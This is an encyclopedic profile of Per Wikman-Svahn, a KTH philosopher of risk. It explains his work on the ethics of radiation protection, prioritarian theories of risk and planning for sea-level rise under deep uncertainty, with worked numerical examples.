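# Per Wikman-Svahn: philosopher of risk at KTH Royal Institute of Technology

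## Who is Per Wikman-Svahn, and how did an engineer become a philosopher of risk?

Per Wikman-Svahn is a Swedish philosopher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. He works on the ethics of risk and on decisions that people must make without knowing the odds. He trained as an engineer and worked as one for a few years, and he still writes mainly about problems that engineers and public officials face. He wrote his two theses on radiation protection, and has since worked mostly on how towns can prepare for rising seas and on value judgments in climate science. OpenAI names him among the outside testers of its AI model GPT-4o.

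Wikman-Svahn writes on his KTH page, *Per Wikman Svahn*, that most of his research relates to the philosophy of risk and uncertainty. The philosophy of risk is the study of what risk is, how people can know it, and when it is right to impose it on others.

### What "risk" means

The word "risk" has several technical meanings, and people who argue about a risk often have different ones in mind. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher at KTH who has written with Wikman-Svahn, distinguished five, using smoking as his example. A risk can be an unwanted event that may happen, as lung cancer is for smokers. It can also be the cause of such an event, as when doctors call smoking a health risk. Engineers often mean a probability, and Hansson put the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life as high as 50 per cent. Professional risk analysts usually mean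 expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the person deciding knows the probabilities.

Expected harm is the meaning of risk that matters most for public policy, and there is a good case for using it. Suppose a region will have about 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, random variation evens out, so making seat belts compulsory will save about a hundred people a year. Rare events do not even out in this way. Hansson compared a 0.001 chance of killing fifty people with a 0.1 chance of killing one. The first gives 0.05 expected deaths and the second 0.1, but nobody can know beforehand that choosing the first will mean fewer deaths. He allowed that choosing it may still be sensible as part of a policy that covers a great many decisions.

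His main objection concerns fairness, and it applies even when the arithmetic is reliable. In one example, gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory, and only one repairman can fix it. If the managers send him in, he has a 0.9 chance of dying. If they let the gas out instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.001 chance of dying, which makes ten expected deaths against 0.9. Anyone who minimises expected deaths must send the repairman. Hansson thought a rational person could refuse, because it would be unfair to put so much danger on one individual. A more ordinary case is a polluting factory. Its economic benefits to the whole country may exceed the total damage to health, while the people next door bear all of that damage and get only a small share of the money. Adding everything up hides who gains, who loses and whether people chose the danger. Hansson thought it makes a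 moral difference whether people risk their own lives or someone else's to get rich.

Saying what should replace the sum is much harder. If a person's right to life forbade everyone else to create any chance of killing them, nobody could drive a car in a town. Requiring consent would not solve the problem, because any resident could veto another's car or coal fire. Hansson concluded that none of the main moral theories dealt adequately with risk. A less drastic response is to keep the sum but give more weight to harms that fall on people who are already badly off. Wikman-Svahn later defended a theory of this kind.

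Hansson also argued that probabilities are hardly ever known for certain outside textbook cases with dice and coins, so almost all real decisions are decisions under uncertainty. One of his examples was low-dose radiation. Only someone who is absolutely sure of the current estimates of its effects can treat exposure as a matter of known probabilities. Wikman-Svahn started with radiation and moved on to sea-level rise, a standard case of deep uncertainty, in which the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the right model.

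### From engineering to radiation ethics

The fullest account of his early career is Hanna Kalla's interview for KTH, *He examines adaptations in society to climate change during times of deep uncertainty* (2021). Wikman-Svahn told her that he came across questions of ethics and technology while studying in Linköping, and became fascinated by philosophy during his master's degree. He then worked as an engineer for a few years and became increasingly interested in social issues and philosophy.

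The English text of the interview calls him a "civil engineer", probably a literal translation of *civilingenjör*, a Swedish title for graduates in any branch of engineering. *Militär forskning och forskningens militarisering*, an introduction to the history of Swedish military research by Bergelin, Lundin and Stenlås, uses *civilingenjör* for a man who went to work on homing missiles in 1947. KTH does not name Wikman-Svahn's branch, and the English term is not good evidence that he trained to build roads or bridges.

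He had joined the philosophers at KTH by 2003. That year he, Hansson and several of the division's doctoral students were among the ten authors of a report for the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate comparing how eight government agencies carry out inspections (Nihlén Fahlquist 2015, *Publications*). He is listed as "Wikman, P.", and he used the same surname for his first journal articles, two 2004 papers in the *Journal of Radiological Protection* (KTH, *Publikationer av Per Wikman Svahn*). A search for his present surname can easily miss them. From 2006 on he published as Wikman-Svahn.

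In 2006 he took his licentiate, a Swedish degree about midway to the doctorate, with a thesis called *Ethical Aspects of Radiation Protection*. It consists of a summary and three essays. In the first he surveyed the field and picked out four areas of ethical difficulty:

- the value judgments that enter scientific risk assessment when the evidence is uncertain;
- the way risks and benefits fall on different people, in different places and at different times;
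- the setting of limits when no level of exposure is known to be free of risk;
- the fairness of the procedures by which a society decides.

The second essay is about a proposal to leave very small risks to individuals out of radiation protection. In the third, he asked what makes one distribution of radiation doses better than another and built a mathematical framework for comparing them. He published a version of it with Hansson and Martin Peterson in the *Journal of Radiological Protection* the same year. Peterson had earned his doctorate at KTH in 2003 with a thesis on decision rules.

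### A division with many theses on risk

Others at KTH were working on these questions too. KTH's *Dissertations*, the Division of Philosophy's record of theses, lists nine licentiate theses in philosophy for 2006, six of them on risk or safety. Niklas Möller wrote on safety and decision-making, Madeleine Hayenhjelm on trust and vulnerability, Jonas Clausen Mork on safety factors, and Nicolas Espinoza on risks that are difficult to compare. Hélène Hermansson wrote on the ethics of risk management. She argued that the usual cost-benefit model fails to respect the individual's right not to face unfair risks, which is close to Hansson's point about the repairman.

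The division is small. In KTH's *Department of Philosophy and History Self-evaluation* (2021), it reported four faculty members, seven researchers and seven doctoral students, and called its mix of applied and theoretical philosophy its hallmark. Its doctoral students compile a thesis from four to six published or publishable articles instead of writing a monograph. The division also tries to publish some of its work outside philosophy, where engineers and regulators will read it.

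Wikman-Svahn's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Ethical Aspects of Radiation Risk Management*, follows that pattern, with an introduction and five articles. He assumed that moral philosophers and risk managers can help each other, because philosophical concepts can improve risk analysis and regulators' rules are useful for testing moral theories. Hansson wrote similarly in *Ethics and radiation protection* that philosophers could learn from radiation protection how to find workable answers to problems that may be insoluble in principle.

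The articles on small doses and on dose distributions continue the work of the licentiate. The opening survey became a review of the social and ethical issues that nuclear power raises for radiation protection, with more attention to communication and to the influence of the people affected. Two articles took up new subjects. One sets out the weighted approach to risk mentioned above, on which Wikman-Svahn later published a paper with Lars Lindblom, another KTH philosopher, *Toward a Responsibility‑Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* (KTH, 2018). The other, which he and Möller had published in 2011, responds to the Fukushima nuclear disaster and deals with dangers that people ignore despite the evidence.

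It is less clear who supervised him, and KTH's record of theses does not list supervisors. Hansson is the obvious guess, since the two had worked together since at least 2003 and Hansson co-wrote one of the thesis articles. However, Peterson also co-wrote one, and co-authorship does not prove supervision.

### Defence research and climate adaptation

In the interview, KTH says he worked at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) "after his doctoral studies" and began working on climate risks there. This suggests he joined in 2012 or later, but his publications make the date less certain. He co-wrote *Assessing socially disruptive technological change* (Carlsen et al., 2010) with Henrik Carlsen, Karl Henrik Dreborg and three others. Carlsen and Dreborg had written a report for FOI on scenarios for climate adaptation two years earlier. The 2010 paper proposes four principles for advising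 decision-makers on technologies that could upset a society. It reports that no existing method satisfies all four and sketches a new one that brings together several kinds of expert.

So he may already have been at FOI in 2010, with his thesis unfinished, though the record doesn't confirm it. A job elsewhere would help explain the long gap of six years between his licentiate and doctorate, but Clausen Mork took just as long. The paper could equally have come out of a joint project between the agency and the university, because Hansson and two of the division's licentiate students, Marion Godman and Linda Johansson, were also authors.

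Carlsen became one of his most regular co-authors. Their joint papers, which date from 2010 to 2017, are mostly about scenarios, or detailed descriptions of how the future might go. They cover how to tailor scenarios to a particular place, how to choose a small set that is still useful for policy, and how to be open about how scenarios were made. One paper is about future robots for civil protection. SRPoiSE's *Per Wikman-Svahn*, a short biography from a consortium for socially relevant philosophy of science and engineering, credits him with extensive experience of scenario methods and of research into emerging technologies and autonomous systems, some of it in EU-funded projects.

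Annika Carlsson Kanyama is the other long-standing collaborator from this side of his career. In 2006, FOI's magazine, Framsyn, described her as an FOI researcher. Her first joint paper with Wikman-Svahn, a study of how Swedish municipalities plan for sea-level rise, appeared in 2013. Their 2024 publication on a web-based planning tool is the most recent work on KTH's list of his publications, updated in August 2026.

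He has worked on climate adaptation projects at KTH since 2015. He led one of them, SEA-RIMS, on the ethics of sea-level rise, with partners that included six municipalities. In 2021, he and Anna Wedin published a method for bringing people's values into planning for an uncertain sea level. Wedin completed her licentiate at the division that year and her doctorate the next, both on the ethics of adapting to sea-level rise.

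### Present post, teaching and committees

Wikman-Svahn is a researcher in KTH's Division of Philosophy. He is responsible for its courses in the philosophy of risk, which the division offers to advanced students, doctoral students and, in a separate version, working professionals. KTH describes the version for professionals as popular, and its participants bring practical cases from their own fields. He also teaches research ethics at several levels and runs a doctoral course called The Sustainable Scientist. His teaching is still connected to his engineering background, since KTH lists him as a teacher on the first-cycle degree project in engineering physics.

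Outside the university, he sits on the scientific council of the Swedish Risk Academy (Riskkollegiet) and on the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' National Committee for Radiation Protection Research. He was elected to the committee in 2018, according to KTH's *Per Wikman-Svahn has been elected as a member of The National Committee* (2018). By then, most of his new papers were about the climate.

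## What did he argue about small radiation doses and the fair sharing of risk?

Wikman-Svahn's early papers criticise the rules recommended by the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity founded in 1928. Most countries base their radiation law on these recommendations. The commission has three principles. Justification requires any decision that changes people's exposure to do more good than harm. Optimisation requires doses to be as low as is reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. The third principle limits the dose that any one person may receive from regulated sources. For members of the public, the limit is 1 millisievert (mSv) a year. The sievert is a unit of ionizing radiation dose that takes account of biological harm. Natural sources give the average person about 2.4 mSv a year. A single CT scan, to which the public limit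 does not apply, adds roughly 5 mSv, according to *Communicating radiation risk in healthcare* (2026).

The principles are based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. The ICRP applies the model to doses below about 100 mSv and puts the risk of fatal cancer at about 5 per cent per sievert, so 1 mSv carries a risk of about one in 20,000. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. The ICRP halves the risk when it extrapolates from high doses to low ones, because low doses seem to do less harm per unit. It calls the model prudent and admits that evidence to verify it is unlikely to appear. In 2005, the French academies of science and medicine argued for a practical threshold instead.

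If no dose is free of risk, whoever sets a dose limit has to decide how much risk people should accept. In *Radiation protection issues related to the use of nuclear power*, Wikman-Svahn (2012) described how the difficulties vary with the situation. Planned exposures, such as those from running a power station, raise questions about large populations, future generations, possible accidents and the environment. In an emergency, or where radiation is already present, some people receive much higher doses than others, and economic and social complications make it hard to compare protective measures without value judgments.

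### Doses too small to regulate

In 1999 Roger Clarke, then chairman of the ICRP, suggested rebuilding the system around "controllable dose". According to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, he wanted to deal with the system's "apparent incoherence". The Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation protection, saw no need for a new term but favoured controlling each individual's dose "irrespective of how many people are exposed".

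ICRP's *The Evolution of the System of Radiological Protection*, a memorandum on recommendations then planned for 2005, quantified the idea. Under its proposal, regulators need take no further interest in an activity that is not frivolous and gives even the most exposed person less than about 0.01 mSv in a year. The reasoning was that a source safe enough for the individual is safe enough for society. The commission also objected, with reason, to regulators' use of "collective dose", the average dose multiplied by the number of people, which had produced "seriously misleading predictions of deaths". It preferred a table showing how many people receive each level of dose, and when.

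Wikman-Svahn opposed the cut-off in *Trivial risks and the new radiation protection system* (2004). He argued that risks that are trivial individually can add up in three ways. As an illustration, the ICRP's own coefficient implies that a dose of 0.01 mSv gives a person a one in two million chance of a fatal cancer.

Many small risks may fall on the same person. A hundred sources that each give someone 0.01 mSv a year bring that person to the public dose limit, though each source alone is below the cut-off.

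Small risks to many people may also add up to a large expected harm. If 100 million people each receive 0.01 mSv a year, the expected number of deaths is 50 for every year of exposure.

His other worry, similar but distinct, was that several people will probably be harmed. Suppose 10 million people receive the dose and the expected number of deaths is five. If the cancers occur independently, the chance of at least three deaths is about 88 per cent. A machine with a one in two million chance of killing all 10 million people at once would carry the same risk for each person and the same expected number of deaths, but almost certainly nobody would die. Someone who minds being nearly sure of killing a few people therefore has a reason to object to the radiation that does not apply to the machine.

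A concession in the memorandum supports his argument. Regulators had once used collective dose to stop long-lived radioactive substances from building up around the world. The commission accepted that a similar procedure might be needed again if nuclear power expanded greatly. In that case, protecting individuals from one source at a time would not be enough to protect society.

Wikman-Svahn thought the cut-off was also hard to justify by appealing to rights, which protect each person individually, regardless of totals. A right against being put in danger does not obviously lapse because the danger is small, and a person who gets cancer has the same complaint however many others escaped. But a right against every risk would forbid almost everything, as Hansson's example of driving in a town shows. A defender of rights therefore needs some account of which small risks are permissible, and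 a fixed number of millisieverts is not such an account.

His remedy was to allow exclusions case by case, on condition that the expected harm is small. A source that gives 0.01 mSv to each of 200 people would easily qualify, with 0.0001 expected deaths, but one that gives the same dose to 100 million people probably would not. This deals with large populations, but by itself it does not stop small risks from adding up for one person. A hundred sources could each meet the condition while exposing the same 200 people, so someone still has to keep track of the total dose.

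Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) later went further in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, arguing that a theory of how people ought to decide should not include a threshold below which risks can be ignored. They held that such a threshold either lets people ignore things they should not, such as the certainty that somebody will die, or cannot be applied by ordinary people with limited time and information. Wikman-Svahn's proposal still lets regulators ignore a small risk once they have checked how many people face it.

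D. J. Higson objected to the 2004 paper, and Wikman-Svahn replied in the same year's volume of the journal. KTH's *Publications by Per Wikman Svahn* lists the reply as "On effects of low doses: Reply", a title that suggests they disagreed more about biology than ethics. That would fit a professional society's statement, which Higson helped to draft, that doses well below 0.1 mSv a year carry so little risk, if any, that rules to control them are unwarranted.

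This kind of objection is serious, because if a dose of 0.01 mSv does no harm, 100 million such doses to different people do no harm either, and there are no longer 50 expected deaths. The only remaining worry would be that one person's small doses from many sources might together pass a threshold. But doubt about the linear model is not enough to bring the expected deaths to zero. Someone who thinks the model has a 50% chance of being right, and otherwise expects no harm, should still expect 25 deaths. That number is an average over two theories, not a forecast, which may be why the ICRP warns public health planners against calculating hypothetical cases from very small doses to large populations over very long periods. The warning is reasonable if people mistake such figures for counts of actual deaths, but it does not show that the number of people exposed is irrelevant.

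Whether small doses cause harm is still unsettled. *Communicating radiation risk in healthcare* reports that there is no definitive epidemiological evidence of harm below 100 mSv, though some large studies have found excess cancers at those doses. *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model* (2024) argues that radiation protection requires some assumption about small doses, and that relying partly on ethics and experience to choose one does not make the system unscientific. According to NEI Magazine, President Trump has told the US nuclear regulator to reconsider the linear model and the aim of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable.

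The ICRP's 2007 recommendations based exclusion on whether an exposure can be controlled, not on how small it is. Legislators may exclude exposures that nobody can control, such as radiation from the potassium in the human body or cosmic rays at ground level. Regulators may also exempt a source when the effort of controlling it would be excessive compared with the risk. This is closer to Wikman-Svahn's case-by-case approach than the cut-off was, although it does not adopt his condition on expected harm, and there is no sign that his paper caused the change. COMARE (2025), a British advisory committee on radiation and health, still reasoned from individual risk when it calculated that an acceptable yearly risk of between one in a million and one in 100,000 corresponds to roughly 0.01 to 0.1 mSv. The calculation does not take into account the number of people exposed.

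### Comparing distributions of dose

Regulators who count everyone's dose must still decide how to distribute it. In *Ethics and radiation protection*, Hansson treated the conflict between protecting individuals and doing best for the group as an old problem of moral philosophy. In *Principles of protection* (2006), he, Wikman-Svahn and Peterson addressed this conflict by using preference logic, the formal study of the relation "better than", to compare whole distributions of individual doses. This let them state principles from radiation protection, moral philosophy and welfare economics in the same terms and check which properties each one has.

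They found a problem with strict individual limits, which can rule out a plan with a much lower total dose. For example, with a limit of 1, three people might receive doses of (1.1, 0, 0) under one plan and (1, 1, 1) under another. A regulator who applies the limit first and optimises afterwards must reject the first plan, because one person is slightly over. The second plan is allowed, although it gives two people a full unit each to spare the other a tenth of a unit. It nearly triples the total dose and, on the linear model, the expected number of cancers.

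The paper concluded that it may be better to give extra weight to doses above the limit, in proportion to the excess. In a simple version, a regulator adds up all the doses and then adds five times the amount by which any dose exceeds 1. The first plan scores 1.1 plus 0.5, or 1.6, and the second scores 3. A lower score is better, so the first plan is better, and it remains better for any extra weight below 19. The rule still protects individuals. Although (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) have the same total, the concentrated dose scores 13 and the evenly spread one scores 3.

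The ICRP had tried something similar. It once suggested putting a higher price on each unit of collective dose when individuals received larger doses, but hardly anyone adopted the procedure. It later relied on "dose constraints", which cap the dose a person may receive from a single source, to limit the unfairness of adding up everyone's doses.

A firm cap does have an advantage over a weight. With the weight of five used above, giving one person a dose of 10 scores 55, while giving sixty people a dose of 1 scores 60. Under the weighted rule, one person should therefore take ten times the limit to spare the sixty, as in Hansson's repairman example. A larger weight would prevent this, but the same problem would return with a large enough group. The rule also ignores inequality below the limit, so doses of (1, 0, 0) score the same as three equal doses of a third. Whether these results are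 acceptable depends on how far one thinks a person's protection should give way to the number of others who benefit.

### Priority for the worse off, and responsibility

The paper with Lindblom is about risk policy in general. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom were answering Carl Cranor, a philosopher who has long criticised the practice of judging risks by probabilities and consequences alone. Cranor listed nine things that bear on whether a risk is acceptable. Six concern choice and control:

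- whether people take the risk or have it imposed on them;
- whether it comes from their own pursuits or from public policy;
- how far they can control it;
- whether its source is natural or human;
- whether they can identify it;
- whether they accept it voluntarily.

The others are the relationship between whoever creates a risk and whoever bears it, the size and probability of the harms and benefits, and how important the activity is in a person's life. For example, a committed mountaineer may accept dangers when climbing that she would not accept when driving to the supermarket.

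Cranor thought his list favoured non-consequentialist theories, in which an action's overall consequences do not settle whether it is right. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom replied that a consequentialist can account for every item on it. They argued that the six items about choice amount to holding people responsible for free and informed decisions, and that an assessment of consequences can include the rest. They also criticised Cranor for leaving out efficiency. In their view, it should matter whether ten people or ten million face the same small risk, which had been the point of the paper on trivial doses.

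The theory they defended draws on three philosophers. Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck, the result of a deliberate gamble, from brute luck, which people do not choose. He thought fairness requires society to even out only brute luck. Derek Parfit proposed the priority view, or prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Richard Arneson combined the two ideas in "responsibility-catering prioritarianism".

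To make it usable, they borrowed a framework from the legal scholar Matthew Adler. A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes by combining the well-being of all individuals into one number. If uᵢ(x) is the well-being, or utility, of person i in outcome x, a utilitarian simply adds up the utilities. A prioritarian first puts each one through a function g:

W(x) = Σ g(uᵢ(x))

The function always rises, but more and more slowly, so a unit of well-being counts for less the more a person already has. The square root is an example. Suppose two people have utilities of 3 and 1, and a policy can give one extra unit to either. Helping the better-off person gives √4 + √1 = 3, and helping the worse-off person gives √3 + √2, or about 3.15, so helping the worse-off person is better. The published paper has the wrong policy as the better one here, though the direction of its inequality is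 correct.

In the family of functions that Adler favours, the parameter γ sets how much priority the worse off get, and choosing it is a moral decision. As γ approaches zero, the rule becomes utilitarian, and as it approaches infinity, only the worst-off person counts. The square root corresponds to γ = 0.5.

Giving priority to the worse off is different from spreading risk evenly, as a puzzle the paper takes from the philosopher James Lenman shows. Twenty million people each face a one in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to one in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to one in 100,000 for the remaining million, leaving 11. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom say that a theory of risk should be able to weigh the fairness of the first policy against the efficiency of the second. Yet if everyone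 is otherwise equally well off, the square-root rule picks the second, just as counting deaths does. A one in 100,000 chance of death hardly lowers a person's expected well-being, so the rule treats the million at higher risk as barely worse off. It would give them substantial priority only if they were already poor or ill.

Responsibility comes in through a change in what goes into the function. In place of actual expected utility, the authors use "responsibility-adjusted utility", vᵢ(x). This is the utility that person i could normally be expected to achieve, given the circumstances outside that person's control. The rule becomes:

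W(x) = Σ g(vᵢ(x))

Their example has two people. Jack does not smoke and has an expected utility of 90. Jill smokes and has 70. Policy A is a general health programme that adds 4 to each. Policy B treats smoking-related disease and adds 8 to Jill alone. A utilitarian is indifferent, since both add 8 in total. With the square root as g, the results depend on where Jill starts:

| Jill's starting utility | Status quo | Policy A | Policy B | Best |
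|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, her actual expected level | 17.853 | 18.298 | 18.319 | B |
| 90, the norm for non-smokers | 18.974 | 19.391 | 19.386 | A |
| 80, the norm for non-smokers with her disability | 18.431 | 18.861 | 18.868 | B |

In the first row, Jill gets priority because she is worse off. In the second, she loses that priority because the whole gap between her and Jack is considered her own doing. In the third, she was born with a disability that would have brought her down to 80 even if she had never smoked, so she regains priority for that part of the gap.

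The margins are tiny, but the switch from one policy to the other does not depend on the square root. Both policies add the same total, so any function of the required shape gives a higher score to the policy that leaves the two people closer together. That policy is B if Jill's starting level is below 86 and A if it is above. The ranking in this example therefore depends on the number someone has chosen as normal for Jill, whatever the degree of priority.

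The definition gives only limited help with that number. One official might compare Jill with all non-smokers. Another might compare her with people of the same upbringing and income, many of whom smoke, and get a lower figure. If the comparison included everything that led her to smoke, her adjusted utility would equal her actual utility, and responsibility would play no part in the theory. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom acknowledge that people dispute how free the choice to smoke is. They say that what counts as a circumstance depends on the application, and that deciding when someone has enough control and knowledge to be responsible takes a value judgment. People therefore have to decide who is to blame in some other way before they can apply the formula.

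The second row also shows how harsh the theory could be. Under Policy B, Jill would actually have 78, still 12 below Jack, but the calculation puts her at 98 and so gives him priority. The authors say they are not arguing for any particular treatment of smokers, and they suggest that responsibility perhaps should not count at all in health care, because everyone should have equal access to it. They also set conditions that would excuse many risk-takers. Someone who takes a dangerous job to survive has hardly chosen freely, and a person who could not have known about a danger has suffered brute luck. After a flood, it matters whether residents built against official warnings or the local government neglected the defences.

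They also doubted that responsibility should affect decisions about the basic structure of society, John Rawls's term for the institutions within which people make their choices. Their example was the choice of an energy system, for which the average person bears no special responsibility. On that view, the neighbours of a nuclear power station would keep whatever priority their actual well-being gives them, regardless of why they live there.

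## How does he think society should plan when probabilities are unknown?

Wikman-Svahn's radiation papers mostly assume that someone can put a number on a risk, even a doubtful one, but there is no agreed number for sea level in 2100. For such problems, he and his co-authors advise planners to find out when a plan would fail, then decide what they must do now and what can wait, rather than rely on a single forecast.

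### The black elephant

After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011, many experts called the accident a completely unpredictable "black swan", as Shrader-Frechette noted in *Fukushima, Flawed Epistemology, and Black-Swan Events* (2011). The term comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who gives a black swan three attributes in a passage quoted by Pielke (2011): nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and people afterwards concoct explanations that make it look predictable.

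Möller and Wikman-Svahn (2011), in *Black Elephants and Black Swans of Nuclear Safety*, argued that the Fukushima accident was not a black swan, because people already knew about the hazards of large earthquakes and tsunamis. They defined a "black elephant" as a high-impact event that lies beyond regular expectations but that people ignore despite existing evidence. The distinction affects what people can learn from a disaster, because nobody is at fault for failing to foresee a black swan, but somebody should have acted on the evidence for a black elephant.

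Taleb's third attribute is awkward for this idea, since people who look for missed warnings after a disaster will usually find some. Documents from before the event are a partial safeguard, because nobody can invent them later. But the people in charge may have had to choose between those warnings and many others about things that never happened. Anyone who wants to use the label beforehand needs to say how much evidence is enough, and to show that those responsible have it and are not acting on it. The label then describes how people are treating the evidence, without predicting that the disaster will come.

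In a case from Wikman-Svahn's later research, an official in a Swedish coastal municipality knew that the national weather agency's projections left out the rapid collapse of ice sheets, which could raise the sea much further. *The Greatest Benefit Is to Think Differently* (Carlsson Kanyama, Zapico and colleagues, 2024) quotes the official as saying, "We have not dared to raise it to the politicians."

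### Why the sea is hard to predict

Wikman-Svahn and his co-authors use a definition of deep uncertainty in which people may disagree about models, probabilities and how to value the outcomes. Sea-level rise involves all three. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a "likely" rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 if emissions stayed high. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) point out in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* that "likely" left roughly a one-third chance of a result outside that range. The IPCC has since said that it cannot exclude a rise of nearly 2 metres by 2100, or more than 15 metres by 2300, though it has low confidence in these figures.

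Some of the uncertainty is political, because future emissions depend on choices people have not yet made. Much of the rest concerns the ice sheets, where adding a new mechanism to a model can radically change its results. Sriver and colleagues note that assessments have diverged in recent decades as understanding of the physics improved.

Scientists disagree about what the worst case is, so a planner who builds for it risks false confidence if the figure is too low and wasted money if it is too high. A probability distribution gives more guidance, but it can hide how little anyone knows about its extremes. In a Swedish report on the alternatives, Wikman-Svahn (2016) described robust decision-making as the search for strategies that lead to good results even under great uncertainty.

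### Should a port pay for flood protection?

Sriver and colleagues, including Wikman-Svahn, applied one such method to the Port of Los Angeles. High-voltage conduits run under its container terminals, 2.8 metres above mean sea level. The port could make a terminal practically immune to flooding when it next rebuilt it, and the authors assumed this would add 1 per cent to the cost. If the port did not, frequent flooding might later force it to rebuild early and lose the remaining value of the terminal. As a share of the rebuilding cost, the saving from protection is:

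S = e^(−dτ) × (L − τ)/L − c

Here L is the terminal's lifetime in years, τ is the number of years until flooding becomes intolerable, d is the discount rate and c is the cost of protection. If flooding stays tolerable throughout the terminal's lifetime, the port loses c.

Suppose a terminal costs $100 million and should last 80 years, and protecting it from flooding costs $1 million. If flooding puts the terminal out of use after 40 years, the port loses half its value. At the study's discount rate of 5 per cent, that loss is worth about $6.8 million today, so protection is worth buying. If flooding comes after 70 years, the loss is worth only about $0.4 million today, which is less than protection costs.

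The authors tested 500 combinations of five factors whose odds they could not reliably estimate: the speed and starting date of abrupt sea-level rise, the size of short-term extremes such as storm surges, the terminal's lifetime, and how much flooding the port would tolerate. Protection failed the cost-benefit test in 327 cases and passed in 173, saving up to 20 times its cost in a few. The authors chose the cases to cover the whole range, however unlikely some were, so these counts are not probabilities.

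They then searched for what the successful cases had in common. Protection tended to pay off when the sea rose by roughly 2 metres by 2100, the terminal lasted more than 50 years and the short-term extremes grew significantly. Of the 113 cases that met all three conditions, 109 passed the test. The port should therefore pay for protection if it thinks this combination is at least 7 per cent likely.

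Under two sets of projections, the first condition had a 14 to 16 per cent chance of being met. For the overall probability to reach 7 per cent, the port would have to give each of the other two conditions a probability of about 67 per cent or more. None of its terminals had lasted that long, and the growth in extremes was at the high end of the evidence. The paper concludes that the port could reasonably decline to pay.

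A conventional analysis with a probability for every quantity led to the same recommendation. The robust method's advantage here was that the port's managers could see which beliefs would change the decision. The method still used probabilities, since the authors reached the 7 per cent threshold by weighting all the cases within each group equally. The result also depends on the discount rate, which they treated as known. At 2 per cent, the loss after 70 years in the example above would be worth $3.1 million today, and protection would be worth its cost.

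### Adaptive pathways, step by step

The port had one decision to make at one moment. A town can spread its decisions over decades, and the method that Wikman-Svahn's group tested in Sweden, Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, is designed for that. Dutch and British planners have used such approaches for large flood defences. Carstens, Mossberg Sonnek and colleagues (2019), in *Insights from Testing a Modified Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways Approach*, simplified it for small municipalities:

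1. Officials decide what must not happen, such as flooded basements, and how often they could tolerate it.
2. They look up how high the water reaches that often in today's climate and compare it with the altitude of each vulnerable place. The difference is the safety margin, or how far the sea can rise before the risk becomes unacceptable.
3. They list possible measures and the rise up to which each would work.
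4. They join the measures into sequences, called pathways, and choose one.
5. They carry out the first measures, watch the sea, and move to the next measure when it reaches an agreed trigger.

The results for Danderyd, a municipality near Stockholm, included these:

| Vulnerable place | Tolerable frequency | Water level today | Altitude | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basements near the town centre | Once in 100 years | 120 cm | 200 cm | 80 cm |
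| New development at a former petrol station | Once in 100 years | 120 cm | 250 cm | 130 cm |
| Roundabout used by home-care staff | Once in 10 years | 95 cm | 300 cm | 205 cm |
| Sewage pumping station | Once in 100 years | 120 cm | 120 cm | 0 cm |

The pumping station has no margin, so it needs attention now. The basements can wait because they have a margin of 80 centimetres, and nobody has to predict the year it will run out.

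Planners have to set the trigger early enough to finish the work in time. Suppose Danderyd keeps land free for a barrier that would take 20 years to plan and build, and that it will need once the sea has risen 80 centimetres relative to the land. If the sea is rising 1 centimetre a year, work must begin before the rise reaches 60 centimetres, but at 2 centimetres a year it must begin before the rise reaches 40. The town has to watch the speed of the rise as well as its height. The land at Danderyd is also rising, by about 65 centimetres a century, which gives the town more time.

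Carstens and colleagues tried the method in Danderyd, Gävle and Söderhamn. In each place, five to eight officials attended three six-hour workshops. They covered the first four steps but only discussed the last, because monitoring takes decades and the project lasted months. The participants valued working with colleagues from other departments and, according to the researchers, left more confident about handling uncertainty.

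But the officials mostly used their new understanding of uncertainty to justify stronger protection from the start, which was not the kind of plan the method was meant to encourage. Danderyd's group preferred to build new houses 3 metres above the present sea level, 30 centimetres higher than the county recommended. That would protect the houses against a rise of 1.8 metres, and an embankment would protect them against any further rise. The other two groups also relied mainly on fixed measures.

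### Why Swedish planners prefer to build once

Earlier research in the same programme had shown how far ordinary planning was from these methods. Carlsson Kanyama, Wikman-Svahn and Mossberg Sonnek (2019), in *We want to know where the line is*, compared five cases of planning by companies and public authorities with three core principles of robust decision support. They interviewed 22 people and studied 60 documents. Every municipality planned for only one level of global sea-level rise in 2100, which it received from the national authorities.

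Swedish law is one reason to prefer fixed solutions. A detailed development plan can set land use and building heights, but it leaves little or no room to require a measure that will be needed only if the sea reaches a certain level. A municipality can do little more than reserve land for future defences. Wikman-Svahn told KTH in 2021 that this is a problem because the best and cheapest solutions often require flexibility.

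*The flexibility gamble* (2021), by Metzger, Carlsson Kanyama and colleagues including Wikman-Svahn, arg, argues that there is reason to distrust flexible plans even where they are legal, because they need somebody to keep watching for decades, which researchers mostly take for granted. The paper draws on organisation theory, according to which attention is scarce and agencies often fail to carry out what others have decided. Swedish governments have repeatedly merged and reorganised agencies, and one national official remarked, "The Transport Administration may not exist in 30 years." In a survey, three-quarters of municipalities said they lacked the resources for their existing duties to supervise the built environment.

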